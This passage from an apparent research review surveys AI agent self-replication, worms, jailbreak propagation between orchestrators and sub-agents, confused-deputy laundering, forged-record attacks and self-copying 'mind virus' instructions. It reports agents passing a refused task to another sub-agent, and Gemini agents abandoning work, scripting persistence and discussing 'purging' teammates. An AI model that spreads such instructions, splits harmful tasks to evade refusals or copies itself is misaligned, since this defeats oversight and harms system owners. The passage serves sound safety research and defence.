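Real servers would also be harder targets. Each test application had one simple weakness and no firewall or intrusion detection, and the agent could reach the machine's stored login details. The target also needed a suitable graphics processor (GPU) and enough disk space, about 119 GB for the largest model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are both exploitable and powerful enough.

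An agent that rents hardware doesn't have to break into someone else's machine. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single data-centre GPU that costs $1 to $2 an hour, and the largest model needs two GPUs that together cost $5 to $8 an hour. But the agent needs a way to pay and may have to pass the cloud company's identity check, and the company can shut the machine down.

Only the owner of a hijacked machine or whoever monitors its network is likely to notice the copy. Signs include a very large file transfer, unusual GPU activity and network scanning, but companies that work with AI produce much of the same traffic every day. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intrusion. No model provider can intervene, and anyone with the weights can remove the model's safety training.

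Developers have nevertheless given replication less weight in their release rules. Anthropic's safety policy once listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up releases. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview still includes "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" among the pathways it assesses.

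### Worms and cheap devices

A purpose-built system can spread much further than the general-purpose agents in Palisade's tests. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, around a downloadable model small enough to run on one GPU. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original.

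Most approaches to replication require a capable computer at every step, but this worm did not. When it took over a machine with a GPU, it installed the model there. Copies on weaker machines, including small internet-connected devices, sent their requests to that model. The worm used both copied weights and hijacked access to a model, and the attacker paid nothing for additional infections. The worm also read public security advisories and exploited three vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training ended.

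The framework contributed a great deal to this result by giving the model hacking knowledge it lacked and dividing each decision among several specialised prompts. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a skilled attacker could build than of what an ordinary assistant would do after a jailbreak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also describes the test network as deliberately vulnerable. Owners could still stop the spread by patching or isolating machines, revoking credentials and dividing the network into segments.

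The hardware requirement may soon fall further. Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026) reports Anthropic's tests on cheap devices such as off-brand Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. The stronger GLM-5.2 and models above its level completed the whole process in a simplified test. The simplifications included removing some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

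Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems, and ordinary worms have already spread without AI. WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017, whereas Zhou and Freeman expect a population of AI replicators on cheap devices to take days to double. However, AI replicators could work out unfamiliar devices for themselves, and device owners would have to find and clean the infected devices one by one because no central server would be running the copies.

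## Directing other agents: who obeys a compromised one

Extra agents are of little use to an attacker if they refuse the compromised agent's orders. Neither a sub-agent with a fresh context nor an agent already running for another purpose carries the jailbreak, and both still have their underlying model's safety training.

In the coffee example, the jailbroken research assistant could send orders down to its sub-agents or sideways to the library's purchasing agent. A compromised sub-agent could also send misleading reports up to its orchestrator. Researchers have tested all three directions, though the attacks in their experiments usually came from a hostile user, web page or document, and seldom from a jailbroken orchestrator.

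### Why a clean sub-agent might refuse

A jailbreak acts on the model that processes it. If the orchestrator passes on only the task, the sub-agent gets a harmful request without the role-play or slow escalation that made the orchestrator comply. Developers train models to refuse this kind of request.

Some evidence suggests that sub-agents do refuse. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) tested several multi-agent systems running GPT-4o on harmful tasks and recorded which agent, if any, stopped the work. One test used AgentHarm, a set of openly harmful requests, with Microsoft's Magentic-One framework. The planner stopped only 3.5% of these runs, but sub-agents stopped another 52%. In 27%, no agent refused. With Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, the planner stopped none of the runs and sub-agents stopped 82%.

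These runs resemble a compromised orchestrator in that a harmful task got past the agent in charge, but the orchestrator was not working against the sub-agents. In some runs, the planner declined to make a plan and the framework called the sub-agents anyway. A jailbroken orchestrator could disguise the task, or give it to another sub-agent after one refused.

The second of these happened without a jailbroken orchestrator. In one run that Arora and colleagues describe, a sub-agent refused a task, and the orchestrator passed it to a second sub-agent, which completed it. Such overrides were uncommon, occurring in 4.7% of Magentic-One's runs on a set of harmful coding tasks.

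An attacker who controlled the orchestrator could have it try one sub-agent after another until one complied. Suppose each sub-agent refuses 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so at least one would comply about two times in three. Real refusals are probably less independent than this. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents running the same model tend to make the same choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. Ten copies of one model might therefore all refuse or all comply.

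### Trust in the sender's role

A sub-agent exists to carry out its parent's requests, and training to work under an orchestrator may strengthen this deference. The best-known evidence that models trust other agents too much comes from Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*. They tried to make agents running 18 different models install malware on a test computer, and used three routes:

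| Route | Models that installed the malware at least once | Models that resisted |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker types the request | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | Llama 4 |
| The agent reads a document with a hidden command | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 |
| Another agent reads the document and passes on the command | 18 of 18 (100%) | None |

In the third route, only the second agent could use the command line. Llama 4 resisted both the typed request and the poisoned document, but installed the malware when another agent asked it to. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply looser rules to other agents than to people.

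The percentages are the share of models classified as vulnerable. The researchers wrote six versions of the attack, ran each up to three times, and classified a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded. Claude 4 Sonnet counts as vulnerable to typed requests because one of the six versions worked. The peer route was more reliable than this rule alone would suggest, because its most effective version succeeded with every model. The best version of the document attack succeeded with 77.8% of models.

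It is less certain that trust in the sender explains the difference. The typed requests and poisoned documents surrounded the command with urgent, manipulative text, which some models recognised as an attack. The second agent in the peer route received the bare command, and it was working under standing instructions that other agents would call on it to complete operations. Lupinacci and colleagues report no test in which a person sent the bare command to an agent with those instructions, so the plainer wording or the instructions might explain part of the result.

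A follow-up with three of the models gives this explanation some support. The researchers replaced the command line with a tool meant only for checking network connections. The typed and document attacks still worked, but the peer route failed because the second agent took the network address from the message and ignored the rest. Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of any manipulation aimed at the second agent. When they gave that agent a more flexible tool that could also launch other programs, all three models complied again.

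The tested models date from July 2025 or earlier, but *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness with the newer GPT-5.2, caused by how the agents connect. In many systems, an orchestrator calls a sub-agent as if it were a tool, and the sub-agent treats the orchestrator as its user. Text that one agent handles as untrusted data can therefore reach the next as an instruction.

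The demonstration used three agents, each protected by CaMeL, a defence that keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans an agent's actions. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.

1. The database agent retrieved the records, and CaMeL kept the planted instruction away from its planning model.
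2. The orchestrator received the records and summarised them, with its own planning model equally protected.
3. The orchestrator put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to a notification agent.
4. The notification agent treated the entire request as coming from its user. It sent the summary to Julie and emailed the data to the attacker.

No agent in this chain was jailbroken. A jailbroken agent could have written the final request itself, and a defence against untrusted data would not then have helped the notification agent. In broader testing on a benchmark of multi-agent tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that injections succeeded only 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when CaMeL protected each agent separately. Both rates are far below the 100% in the malware study, but that figure measures something different.

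Treating the orchestrator as a user should also offer some protection, because models refuse many requests from users. A sub-agent would still refuse an openly harmful order from its orchestrator. The danger is greater when an order is harmful only because the real user never approved it, as with the email to the outside address. Sending an email is an ordinary task, and the notification agent could not see that the real user had asked only for a Slack message.

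### Tasks split into harmless-looking parts

Splitting a task among sub-agents can remove the information a model needs to recognise harm, because each sub-agent receives its part of the task without the purpose. For example, a sub-agent asked only for a list of a company's employees cannot tell whether the list is for a salesperson or a fraudster. The operators of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in 2025, used this approach.

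Some steps are recognisably harmful however the orchestrator describes them. The orchestrator must also be able to plan the whole task and combine the results itself, because the sub-agents' instructions don't include the overall purpose.

Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, measured how splitting a task affects refusals, using a non-malicious orchestrator. They built 300 desktop tasks in which the user's instruction was innocent but carrying it out could do harm. In some, a link led to a phishing site, and in others, the agent had to forward a document containing confidential passwords.

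Claude 4.5 Sonnet did harm in 73.0% of the tasks when it worked alone and in 92.7% when a GPT-5 orchestrator directed it and broke the tasks into parts. A task counted toward these figures if any of three runs caused harm. The two-agent system could take up to 25 steps, while Claude alone could take 15, so the extra steps may explain part of the increase.

In a smaller experiment, Ding and colleagues isolated the effect of the wording. They chose 43 tasks that Claude had consistently refused when working alone but never refused under the orchestrator. They gave Claude, again working alone, either the user's original instruction or the orchestrator's full list of steps. Claude did harm in 27.9% of tasks with the original instruction and 79.1% with the list. When the researchers had the model reconstruct the user's intention from the list and used that as the instruction, the rate was 86.1%.

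These tasks were selected because splitting them seemed to make a difference, so the increase would be smaller across all 300. The result also suggests that an agent can miss the danger even when it has every part of the task. Dividing the parts among several sub-agents would give each one less information for recognizing the danger.

Jailbreaking the orchestrator would also remove this system's main safeguard, since nearly all refusals came from the orchestrator before it had delegated anything. In a test on 80 tasks, the orchestrator refused 5 when it had to delegate in steps of at most two actions and 15 when it had to describe the whole task at once. Claude, which carried out the steps, refused only one or two in each version. The users' instructions were innocent, so it is unclear how many more Claude would have refused if the orchestrator had been pursuing an openly criminal goal.

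Arora and colleagues also argue that small instructions make harm harder to recognize. Magentic-One gives a sub-agent one action at a time, such as opening a website or clicking a button, while the LangGraph framework lets it complete a larger piece of work. In 66% of Magentic-One's runs on a set of harmful web tasks, no agent refused, compared with 30% of LangGraph's.

But most of that gap came from the planners. LangGraph's planner stopped 52% of the runs and Magentic-One's stopped 3%. In both frameworks, sub-agents stopped about a third of the tasks that got past the planner. The tasks that reached LangGraph's sub-agents were probably harder to recognise as harmful, so small instructions may still have made a difference, but these figures do not establish that.

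Splitting work among agents did not always increase harm. A single GPT-4o agent fully completed 46% of the harmful web tasks, while Magentic-One completed 34% and LangGraph 17%. On the harmful coding tasks, Magentic-One fully completed more than the single agent, 84% compared with 62.5%.

### Weaker models

Companies have a financial reason to run sub-agents on weaker models. Wang and Mannby note that delegating to a cheaper model can cut the price per token (the unit of text by which providers charge) by a factor of ten. An attacker who jailbreaks a strong orchestrator might therefore find its sub-agents easier to misuse than the orchestrator.

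The Qwen3-30B sub-agents stopped 82% of the openly harmful requests but under 1% of the harmful coding tasks, and no agent refused any of the other coding tasks. A small model may recognise a plainly criminal request but fail to see what a piece of code would do.

Weaker models are also often easier to talk out of a correct answer. Wang and Mannby asked 13 models simple questions about short fictional passages, then removed the passage and had another agent argue for the wrong answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed a correct answer to the wrong one on 133 of 180 questions. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 did so once, and GPT-5.5 never did. When the other agent posed as an expert, Haiku switched on 168 questions, Opus on 18 and GPT-5.5 on 20.

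Size and price are imperfect guides to which models give in, since the small GPT-5-nano gave in to an ordinary peer only once. In a related comparison of 18 models, those that best resisted a peer's bare claim were generally the most likely to accept a forged document. Claude Opus 5 never gave in to the bare claim but accepted the forgery 91% of the time. An attacker who controls one agent might therefore need false evidence to persuade a strong model, while a weaker model would accept an assertion.

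### Peers that lie

A compromised agent can send false reports to agents at its own level and lead them to make harmful decisions themselves, without giving any orders. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) found that models rely too heavily on other agents' opinions, even when those opinions contradict what the models know, and make poor use of an agent's past record when deciding whether to trust it.

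Anthropic tested whether its models could detect a lying peer. In each run, a listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict what honest scouts had said. Nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Anthropic compared the models with a policy of trusting every report and with a perfect lie detector. Newer models recovered more of the difference between the two, and the models ranked in the same order across four scenarios.

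The test favoured the listener because there were three honest scouts for each liar and their reports covered some of the same facts. A sub-agent that receives all its information from one compromised orchestrator has nothing to compare it with. The scouts sent information but no requests, so the test did not measure whether a model would carry out a harmful request from a peer it had reason to distrust.

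More suspicious agents may also dismiss an honest agent's warning. In another experiment, Anthropic gave groups of four agents shared evidence for a wrong choice, while individual agents held facts that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. An agent that notices something wrong with another agent might fail to report it or to convince the rest.

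One compromised agent does not necessarily control what a group of agents produces. *Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026) tested a system in which several Analyzer agents work under a Synthesizer. With safety-trained models in every role, 19.5% of final answers to harmful requests were harmful. Replacing one Analyzer with a model that lacked safety training raised this to 27.0%, and replacing the Synthesizer instead raised it to 52.8%. The Synthesizer presumably writes the final answer, so the larger increase may show only that a Synthesizer without safety training can produce harmful answers by itself. Replacing an Analyzer is a better test of whether one agent can influence safety-trained ones, and its effect was modest.

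### The confused deputy

A compromised sub-agent with few permissions may be able to turn the orchestrator or another sub-agent into a confused deputy. The term comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy, which describes a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write to a system's billing file, though its users did not. A user told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name. The compiler had no way to distinguish its own authority from the user's, so it overwrote the company's records.

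In a multi-agent system, the deputy can be any agent that acts on another's message. Suppose a sub-agent can read web pages but cannot run programs. After reading a malicious page, it reports that a program has to run before the task can continue, and the orchestrator asks another sub-agent to run it. Every agent has stayed within its own permissions, but the page's author has run a program on the user's computer.

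*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tests this attack on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. It calls the process laundering, because the attacker's request reaches the orchestrator as a trusted agent's report. The hostile web page displayed a false error message. Orchestrators routinely use error reports to decide what to do next, so a system that recovers well from ordinary errors can also be easy to redirect.

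The table gives the results for GPT-4o. The researchers ran each combination of model and coordination method 60 times, using different error messages and user requests.

| Framework and method of coordination | Trials in which GPT-4o systems ran the malicious code |
|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% |
| CrewAI, default orchestrator | 62% |
| AutoGen, Selector orchestrator | 65% |
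| AutoGen, agents take turns in a fixed order | 73% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% |

When the researchers directly asked the GPT-4o systems to run malicious code, the systems never ran it. They refused 72% of the time, and the other attempts ended in errors or a different action. Three standard prompt injections also failed almost completely. GPT-4o therefore rejected the request when it was recognisable but often acted on it when it arrived as another agent's report. The comparison is less useful for the Gemini models in the study, because they often ran malicious code on request.

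Refusals by individual agents did not always protect the system. In one run, a coding agent refused to write malicious code, and the file-reading agent wrote some with a warning not to execute it. A third agent then executed it. In several other runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added warnings to it, but reported to the orchestrator that the task had succeeded. The orchestrator then told it to run the code.

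These tests used models from 2024, and the frameworks have changed since, so the rates are a poor estimate for current products. The attack also began with a hostile web page and benign agents. A deliberately jailbroken sub-agent could write reports that are more convincing than the text of a fixed page and adapt them to the orchestrator's replies.

An orchestrator may also give a compromised sub-agent more authority. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested how a sub-agent's model label affects the job it gets. In one case, the sub-agent labelled as the orchestrator's own model family received permission to execute commands, while a sub-agent that really belonged to that family but had an outside label could only inspect files. In another, an orchestrator gave the work to a sub-agent that had given risky advice, and let it write files and run programs.

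### Strong orchestrators with weak sub-agents

Wang and Mannby tested unmodified versions of Claude Code and Codex in which a sub-agent searched for information for the orchestrator. Their attack used forged records, not jailbreaks. They stored 180 facts about fictional people and events in files, then added forgeries that supported a wrong answer and left the genuine records in place. Each forgery had two signs a careful reader could notice. It was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had.

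Claude Code used Opus 5 as the orchestrator and Haiku 4.5 as the weaker sub-agent. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol delegated to GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers also wrote their own small framework to control more of the process. The table shows how often each system adopted the wrong answer.

| System and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Sub-agent of the same strength reads them | Weaker sub-agent reads them |
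|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false note from a senior archivist | 1/180 | 0/180 | 20/180 (11%) |
| Claude Code, five forged documents of several kinds | 1/180 | 0/180 | 75/180 (42%) |
| Codex, false note from a senior archivist | 0/180 | 1/180 | 44/180 (24%) |
| Researchers' own framework, several sources repeating the falsehood | 0/540 | 11/540 (2%) | 553/900 (61%) |

The most important control is the column for sub-agents as strong as the orchestrator. The errors almost disappeared there, which suggests that passing information between agents did not cause them. In a second control, which used the same delegation but no forgery in the files, neither product made an error in 180 questions. The researchers also tested whether the sub-agents did worse because the orchestrator had asked them a vaguer question. They gave sub-agents the exact question that the orchestrator would have answered,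 but could do so only in their own framework.

A strong orchestrator sometimes corrected its sub-agent. When Haiku 4.5 read the files on its own, it accepted the five forged documents on 136 of 180 questions, while the full system was wrong on 75. The orchestrator made little difference for the archivist's note, where Haiku was wrong on 22 questions and the system on 20. Repeated measurements of the same question gave different results 13% of the time, so small differences between these figures mean little.

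This may be partly because a summary leaves out the signs of forgery. When Opus 5 read the five forged documents itself, it pointed out the missing catalogue line every time. Haiku's reports mentioned the missing line in only 96 of 180 cases. The system was wrong in 21 of those 96 cases, and in 54 of the 84 where the report omitted it. But the same omission did not predict errors with the archivist's note, and the orchestrator sometimes accepted the false answer even after a warning.

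Models also accepted a forged report more often when it came as a sub-agent's tool result (85%) than when the same text came as a message from a peer (46%). In a simulated chain of three agents, five strong models repeated a corrupted worker's error in 751 of 757 cases. None made the error when they also received the original source.

The researchers made delegation unavoidable by removing the Claude Code orchestrator's tools for reading files and instructing Codex to delegate. This exaggerates the risk in normal use, because an orchestrator that can open the files may check a suspicious answer itself. In a smaller test, telling the orchestrator to check reduced the errors from 15 in 40 to none, and only warning the agents that the files might be unreliable reduced them to 1 in 40.

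Strong models also accepted some forgeries. When GPT-5.6 Sol read the files by itself, it accepted a simple false correction notice on 172 of 180 questions, so a weaker sub-agent could hardly make the result worse. The gap in the table appears only with forgeries that the orchestrator would have rejected but the sub-agent accepts.

The study is weaker evidence about whether agents obey harmful orders. The researchers also tried a forgery that gave the reader an explicit instruction, and every system they tested with it resisted. A sub-agent that accepts a false record might still refuse to attack a server. The results apply more directly to a compromised agent trying to convince a clean orchestrator of something false, such as that a payment has been approved or a file is safe to run. Even then, the attack did not work in a code repository, where an agent could check the claim with a single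 search.

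## Spreading to agents that others started

A compromised agent that controls others by giving orders has to keep giving them. But if it sends an infectious instruction, which each agent that reads it both follows and passes on, shutting down the first agent does not stop the spread.

In the coffee example, the student may have closed the assistant by the time the co-author's agent copies the hidden instruction into its next document. The instruction could also spread through memory that several agents share, a file in a joint project, or a public page where agents read and post.

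A harmful instruction causes an outbreak only if each infected agent infects, on average, more than one other agent before it loses the instruction. Epidemiologists call this average the basic reproduction number, or R₀. An agent that carries out the harmful action but doesn't pass the instruction on causes damage without increasing R₀.

### The growth equation

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, applied a standard model of infectious disease to AI agents. In their model, *N* agents chat in pairs. In each round, a random half of the agents ask questions and the other half answer, and only the questioner can infect its partner. The spread depends on three quantities:

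- *c* is the share of agents that carry the infection.
- *β*, the infection rate, is the chance that a carrier infects a clean agent it questions.
- *γ*, the recovery rate, is the chance that a carrier loses the infection in a given round.

Each round has *N*/2 chats. In a fraction *c*(1 − *c*) of them, the questioner carries the infection and the answerer does not, and a fraction *β* of those chats produce a new carrier. Infection therefore adds *βc*(1 − *c*)/2 to the share of carriers, while recovery removes *γc*:

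d*c*/d*t* = *βc*(1 − *c*)/2 − *γc*

While carriers are rare, 1 − *c* is close to 1, and the right-hand side is roughly (*β*/2 − *γ*)*c*. The share then grows exponentially if *β* is more than 2*γ*. If *β* is 2*γ* or less, the infection dies out, however many agents carried it at the start. A carrier infects up to *β*/2 agents per round and remains a carrier for 1/*γ* rounds on average, so R₀ is *β*/(2*γ*), which is above 1 when *β* is more than 2*γ*.

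Suppose *β* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.1. Each early carrier infects four others, so the infection spreads. Carriers then meet more and more agents that are already infected, while recoveries continue, and the infected share settles at 1 − 2*γ*/*β*, or 75%. Raising the recovery rate to 0.4 would end the outbreak, even though a carrier would still infect 80% of the clean agents it questioned.

The time an outbreak takes to spread through *N* agents grows with the logarithm of *N*, because the number of carriers multiplies by a roughly constant factor in each early round. Starting from one carrier, an outbreak reaches a million agents after about 20 doublings and a billion after about 30. An attacker who jailbroke one agent per round would need a million rounds to reach a million agents.

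In the fastest case, with *β* at 1 and *γ* at 0, the equation gives about 32 rounds to infect 90% of a million agents and 14 more to infect 90% of a billion. These counts are slightly too low because the equation treats time as continuous. Only half the agents ask questions in any round, so the number of carriers grows by about 50% per round at first, and going from a million agents to a billion adds about 17 rounds rather than 14.

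### What the Agent Smith simulation assumed

Gu and colleagues tested the model with LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023 that processes both images and text. Each agent kept an album of recent images. In each exchange, one agent's retrieval program picked an image from its album, the agent asked another agent about it, and the second agent saved a copy to its own album. The researchers altered one image, almost invisibly, so that the retrieval program would usually pick it and LLaVA-1.5 would then produce a harmful sentence they had chosen in advance.

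In simulations with 256 agents, the image started in one agent's album. Within about 15 to 17 rounds, 90% of the agents had produced the harmful sentence at least once. Ordinary prompt injections, written as text or placed in an image, infected no agents.

The best-known result is a simulation of one million agents, nearly all of which produced the harmful sentence within 32 rounds. To save computing time, the researchers started that run with the image in 1,024 albums instead of one, so the infection needed only about ten doublings instead of twenty. By their equation, starting from a single agent would have added about 14 rounds even at the fastest possible rate.

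Three features of the simulation made the infection spread very quickly. Agents were paired at random, so a carrier kept meeting uninfected agents until late in the outbreak. All the agents ran the same model and retrieval program, so an image that worked on one worked on nearly all. The framework also saved an unaltered copy of every image an answering agent received to that agent's album, so the infection never depended on a model choosing to pass something on.

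The researchers relaxed some of these conditions. Albums were queues in which new images pushed out old ones, so agents with shorter albums recovered faster. In one setting, cutting the album from ten images to two reduced the share of agents showing the infection at round 16 from 78% to 54%, and the infection took 23 rounds instead of 18 to reach 90%. The researchers also mixed LLaVA with a second model, InstructBLIP, in equal numbers, and the infection still reached almost every agent. But they had designed the image to work on both models, so the test provides little evidence about a population whose models the attacker has not prepared for.

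### Text that copies itself

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) built an attack that spreads between agents as text and tested it on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. An email, PDF or web page contained instructions for the agent reading it to drop its task, do a job for the attacker, and copy the instructions in full into its output. They cite an earlier worm, by Cohen and colleagues, that could spread by email from one user's assistant to another's.

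Their first tests used a single application in which a document reader passed its work along a line of agents, such as a summariser and an editor. Self-copying text succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the history than when they all saw every message, because one agent that failed to copy the text could stop it from spreading further. An instruction that did not copy itself rarely got beyond the second agent.

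They then simulated towns of GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, with one infected resident in each town at the start. The infection reached all 10 agents in a small town after 4.7 turns on average and all 50 in a larger one after about 10.7, so infecting five times as many agents took little more than twice as long.

That result depended on which memories the agents retrieved. Each agent brought only three memories into a conversation, and the software chose them partly by the model's ratings of their importance. The version that spread also manipulated this rating. Without the manipulation, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero. When the software stops retrieving an infected memory, the effect in the growth equation is the same as if the agent had recovered.

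Newer frameworks let an attacker store an instruction more durably. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack on OpenClaw, which had more than 40,000 active installations. A single message gets the agent to write the instruction into its core configuration. The instruction then survives restarts, runs a harmful payload at each one, and spreads to every new agent that the infected agent contacts. The researchers completed the full attack on a closed testbed with five models, and a test on Hermes showed that the weaknesses were not specific to OpenClaw. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), a later study of worms that spread between platforms, was also confined to controlled research environments.

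### How readily an agent adopts a bad plan

The infection rate depends partly on how often a model goes along with a harmful plan it receives. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent, reports how often several recent models did so.

Their epidemic model is broader than the one in *Agent Smith* because a session can also go wrong spontaneously. In its simplest form, R₀ is the number of other sessions that a compromised session gives work to before it stops, multiplied by the chance that each recipient adopts the harmful plan. If R₀ is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one session reaches an average of 1/(1 − R₀) sessions, including the first. That average is two sessions when R₀ is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9.

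To measure adoption, the researchers built 20 scenarios, such as approving a software release or handling medical data. Each gave the agent two tools for inspecting the situation, a third that would cause harm, and a fourth that would resolve the problem safely. A version of Qwen with weakened refusals began each task and stopped just before using the harmful tool. The tested model then received this unfinished work as its own history, with only the instruction "Continue". For comparison, the researchers also gave the model a legitimate task and, separately, the harmful request without the unfinished work.

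| Model | Harm on a legitimate task | Harm after a direct harmful request | Harm after inheriting unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Each percentage comes from 20 runs, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the first and last columns is very large. A model that almost never starts a harmful plan may often finish one it inherits. Wu and colleagues also tested a model that a third-party service labelled GPT-5.5, with the pending action written out as text. Its rate was 21% after a direct request and 53% after inheriting the work.

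Whether the history ended with a pending action seemed to matter more than how long it was. When the researchers cut the history short, GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 runs where the remaining history ended in a complete tool call, and in none of the 38 where it ended in ordinary text or reasoning.

The experiment did not measure a recovery rate, although recovery is central to the model. An agent that did no harm might have refused, failed or run out of time. DeepSeek did no harm with any of the shortened histories, but it never completed the task safely. It timed out in 22 of 60 runs and left the other 38 unresolved. GLM-5.3 Flash safely completed 7 of 20 tasks when given a quarter of the history and only 1 of 20 when given three quarters, which suggests that an agent further into a bad plan is less likely to abandon it.

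These rates are also a poor guide to how easily a jailbreak spreads between unrelated agents. The recipient was given the harmful plan as its own earlier work, which carries more authority than an email from somebody else's agent. The setup is closer to a sub-agent inheriting its parent's history. It also covered only one handoff, so it did not test whether the recipient would pass the plan on.

In a separate part of the study, Wu and colleagues looked for routes between agents that were supposed to work independently. They examined public software for testing agents and found one popular tool whose default settings put separate test environments on the same network. A file placed in one environment could be read from another. No model took part in this check, so it shows that a route existed but not that agents would find or use it.

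### Whether an infection survives several hops

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tracked how instructions spread through longer chains of agents. They use "mind virus" to mean any idea or goal that leads an agent to pass it on. They had a language model write candidate texts, tested how well each spread, and had the model revise the best ones over many generations.

In one setting, a team of six coding agents included an infected agent that could only send messages, while its teammates had ordinary work to do. A text promoting the supremacy of AI over humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some of the Gemini agents abandoned their tasks, wrote scripts to keep the message in place, and discussed "purging" teammates that had not joined. A harmless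 text about protecting whales spread more widely. When the infected agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to convince the rest, most infections stopped at that teammate.

In the other setting, two agents met and exchanged messages for up to ten turns each, after which the software wiped their contexts, leaving only their files. Newly infected agents then met clean ones. If the chance of infection at each meeting is *p*, the infection grows when each carrier meets more than 1/*p* clean agents.

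The researchers tried four harmful or unwanted actions, from leaving a cryptocurrency advert in a text file to deleting the user's files. They found texts that spread all four with both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, at rates that stayed fairly constant from one hop to the next. The texts that lasted usually told each agent to copy them word for word. Without that instruction, agents paraphrased the text, and a message about American dominance gradually turned into advice about the Linux systems the agents ran on.

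The infection rate depended heavily on where an agent stored the text. As in OpenClaw, each agent had a file of standing instructions that the framework loaded at every start. Carriers with the text in that file infected 55% of the agents they met, so the infection would have kept going if each carrier had about two meetings. Carriers that saved the text in another file infected 17% and would have needed about six meetings. They usually failed because they never mentioned the text in the next session.

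Some models were much harder to infect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the researchers put the text directly into its standing instructions, and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the present risk is real but limited, partly because a short warning in the standing instructions stopped all four infections. They then ran 15 more generations against Haiku with the warning in place, and none of the more than 150 new texts spread past one hop. But they had not used known jailbreaks to improve the texts, and they think a more sophisticated attack might get around the warning.

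### Spread through unrelated words

A warning against suspicious instructions is less useful if the messages contain nothing that looks suspicious. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thought Virus*, using odd associations inside language models. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, is more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal when it favours the number 613, although the two have no obvious connection.

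The researchers told the first of six agents to favour a number linked to a particular animal and to spread its enthusiasm for that number. Each agent then wrote to the next one in line. Afterwards, the researchers asked every agent for its favourite animal and discarded the few conversations that had mentioned the target animal. Because discussing any number could shift the answers, the fair comparison is with randomly chosen numbers. Compared with those, numbers linked to lions made the first agent about 20 times as likely to answer "lion", the second 6 times as likely and the sixth twice as likely. The effect was still statistically clear at the sixth agent for only three of the ten animals.

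The effect on behaviour that matters for safety was small. The researchers used a quiz on common misconceptions to test a chain of three agents, comparing numbers that made the model more truthful with numbers that made it less truthful. The average gap in accuracy was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. Openly instructing the model to behave badly cut its accuracy by about 15 points.

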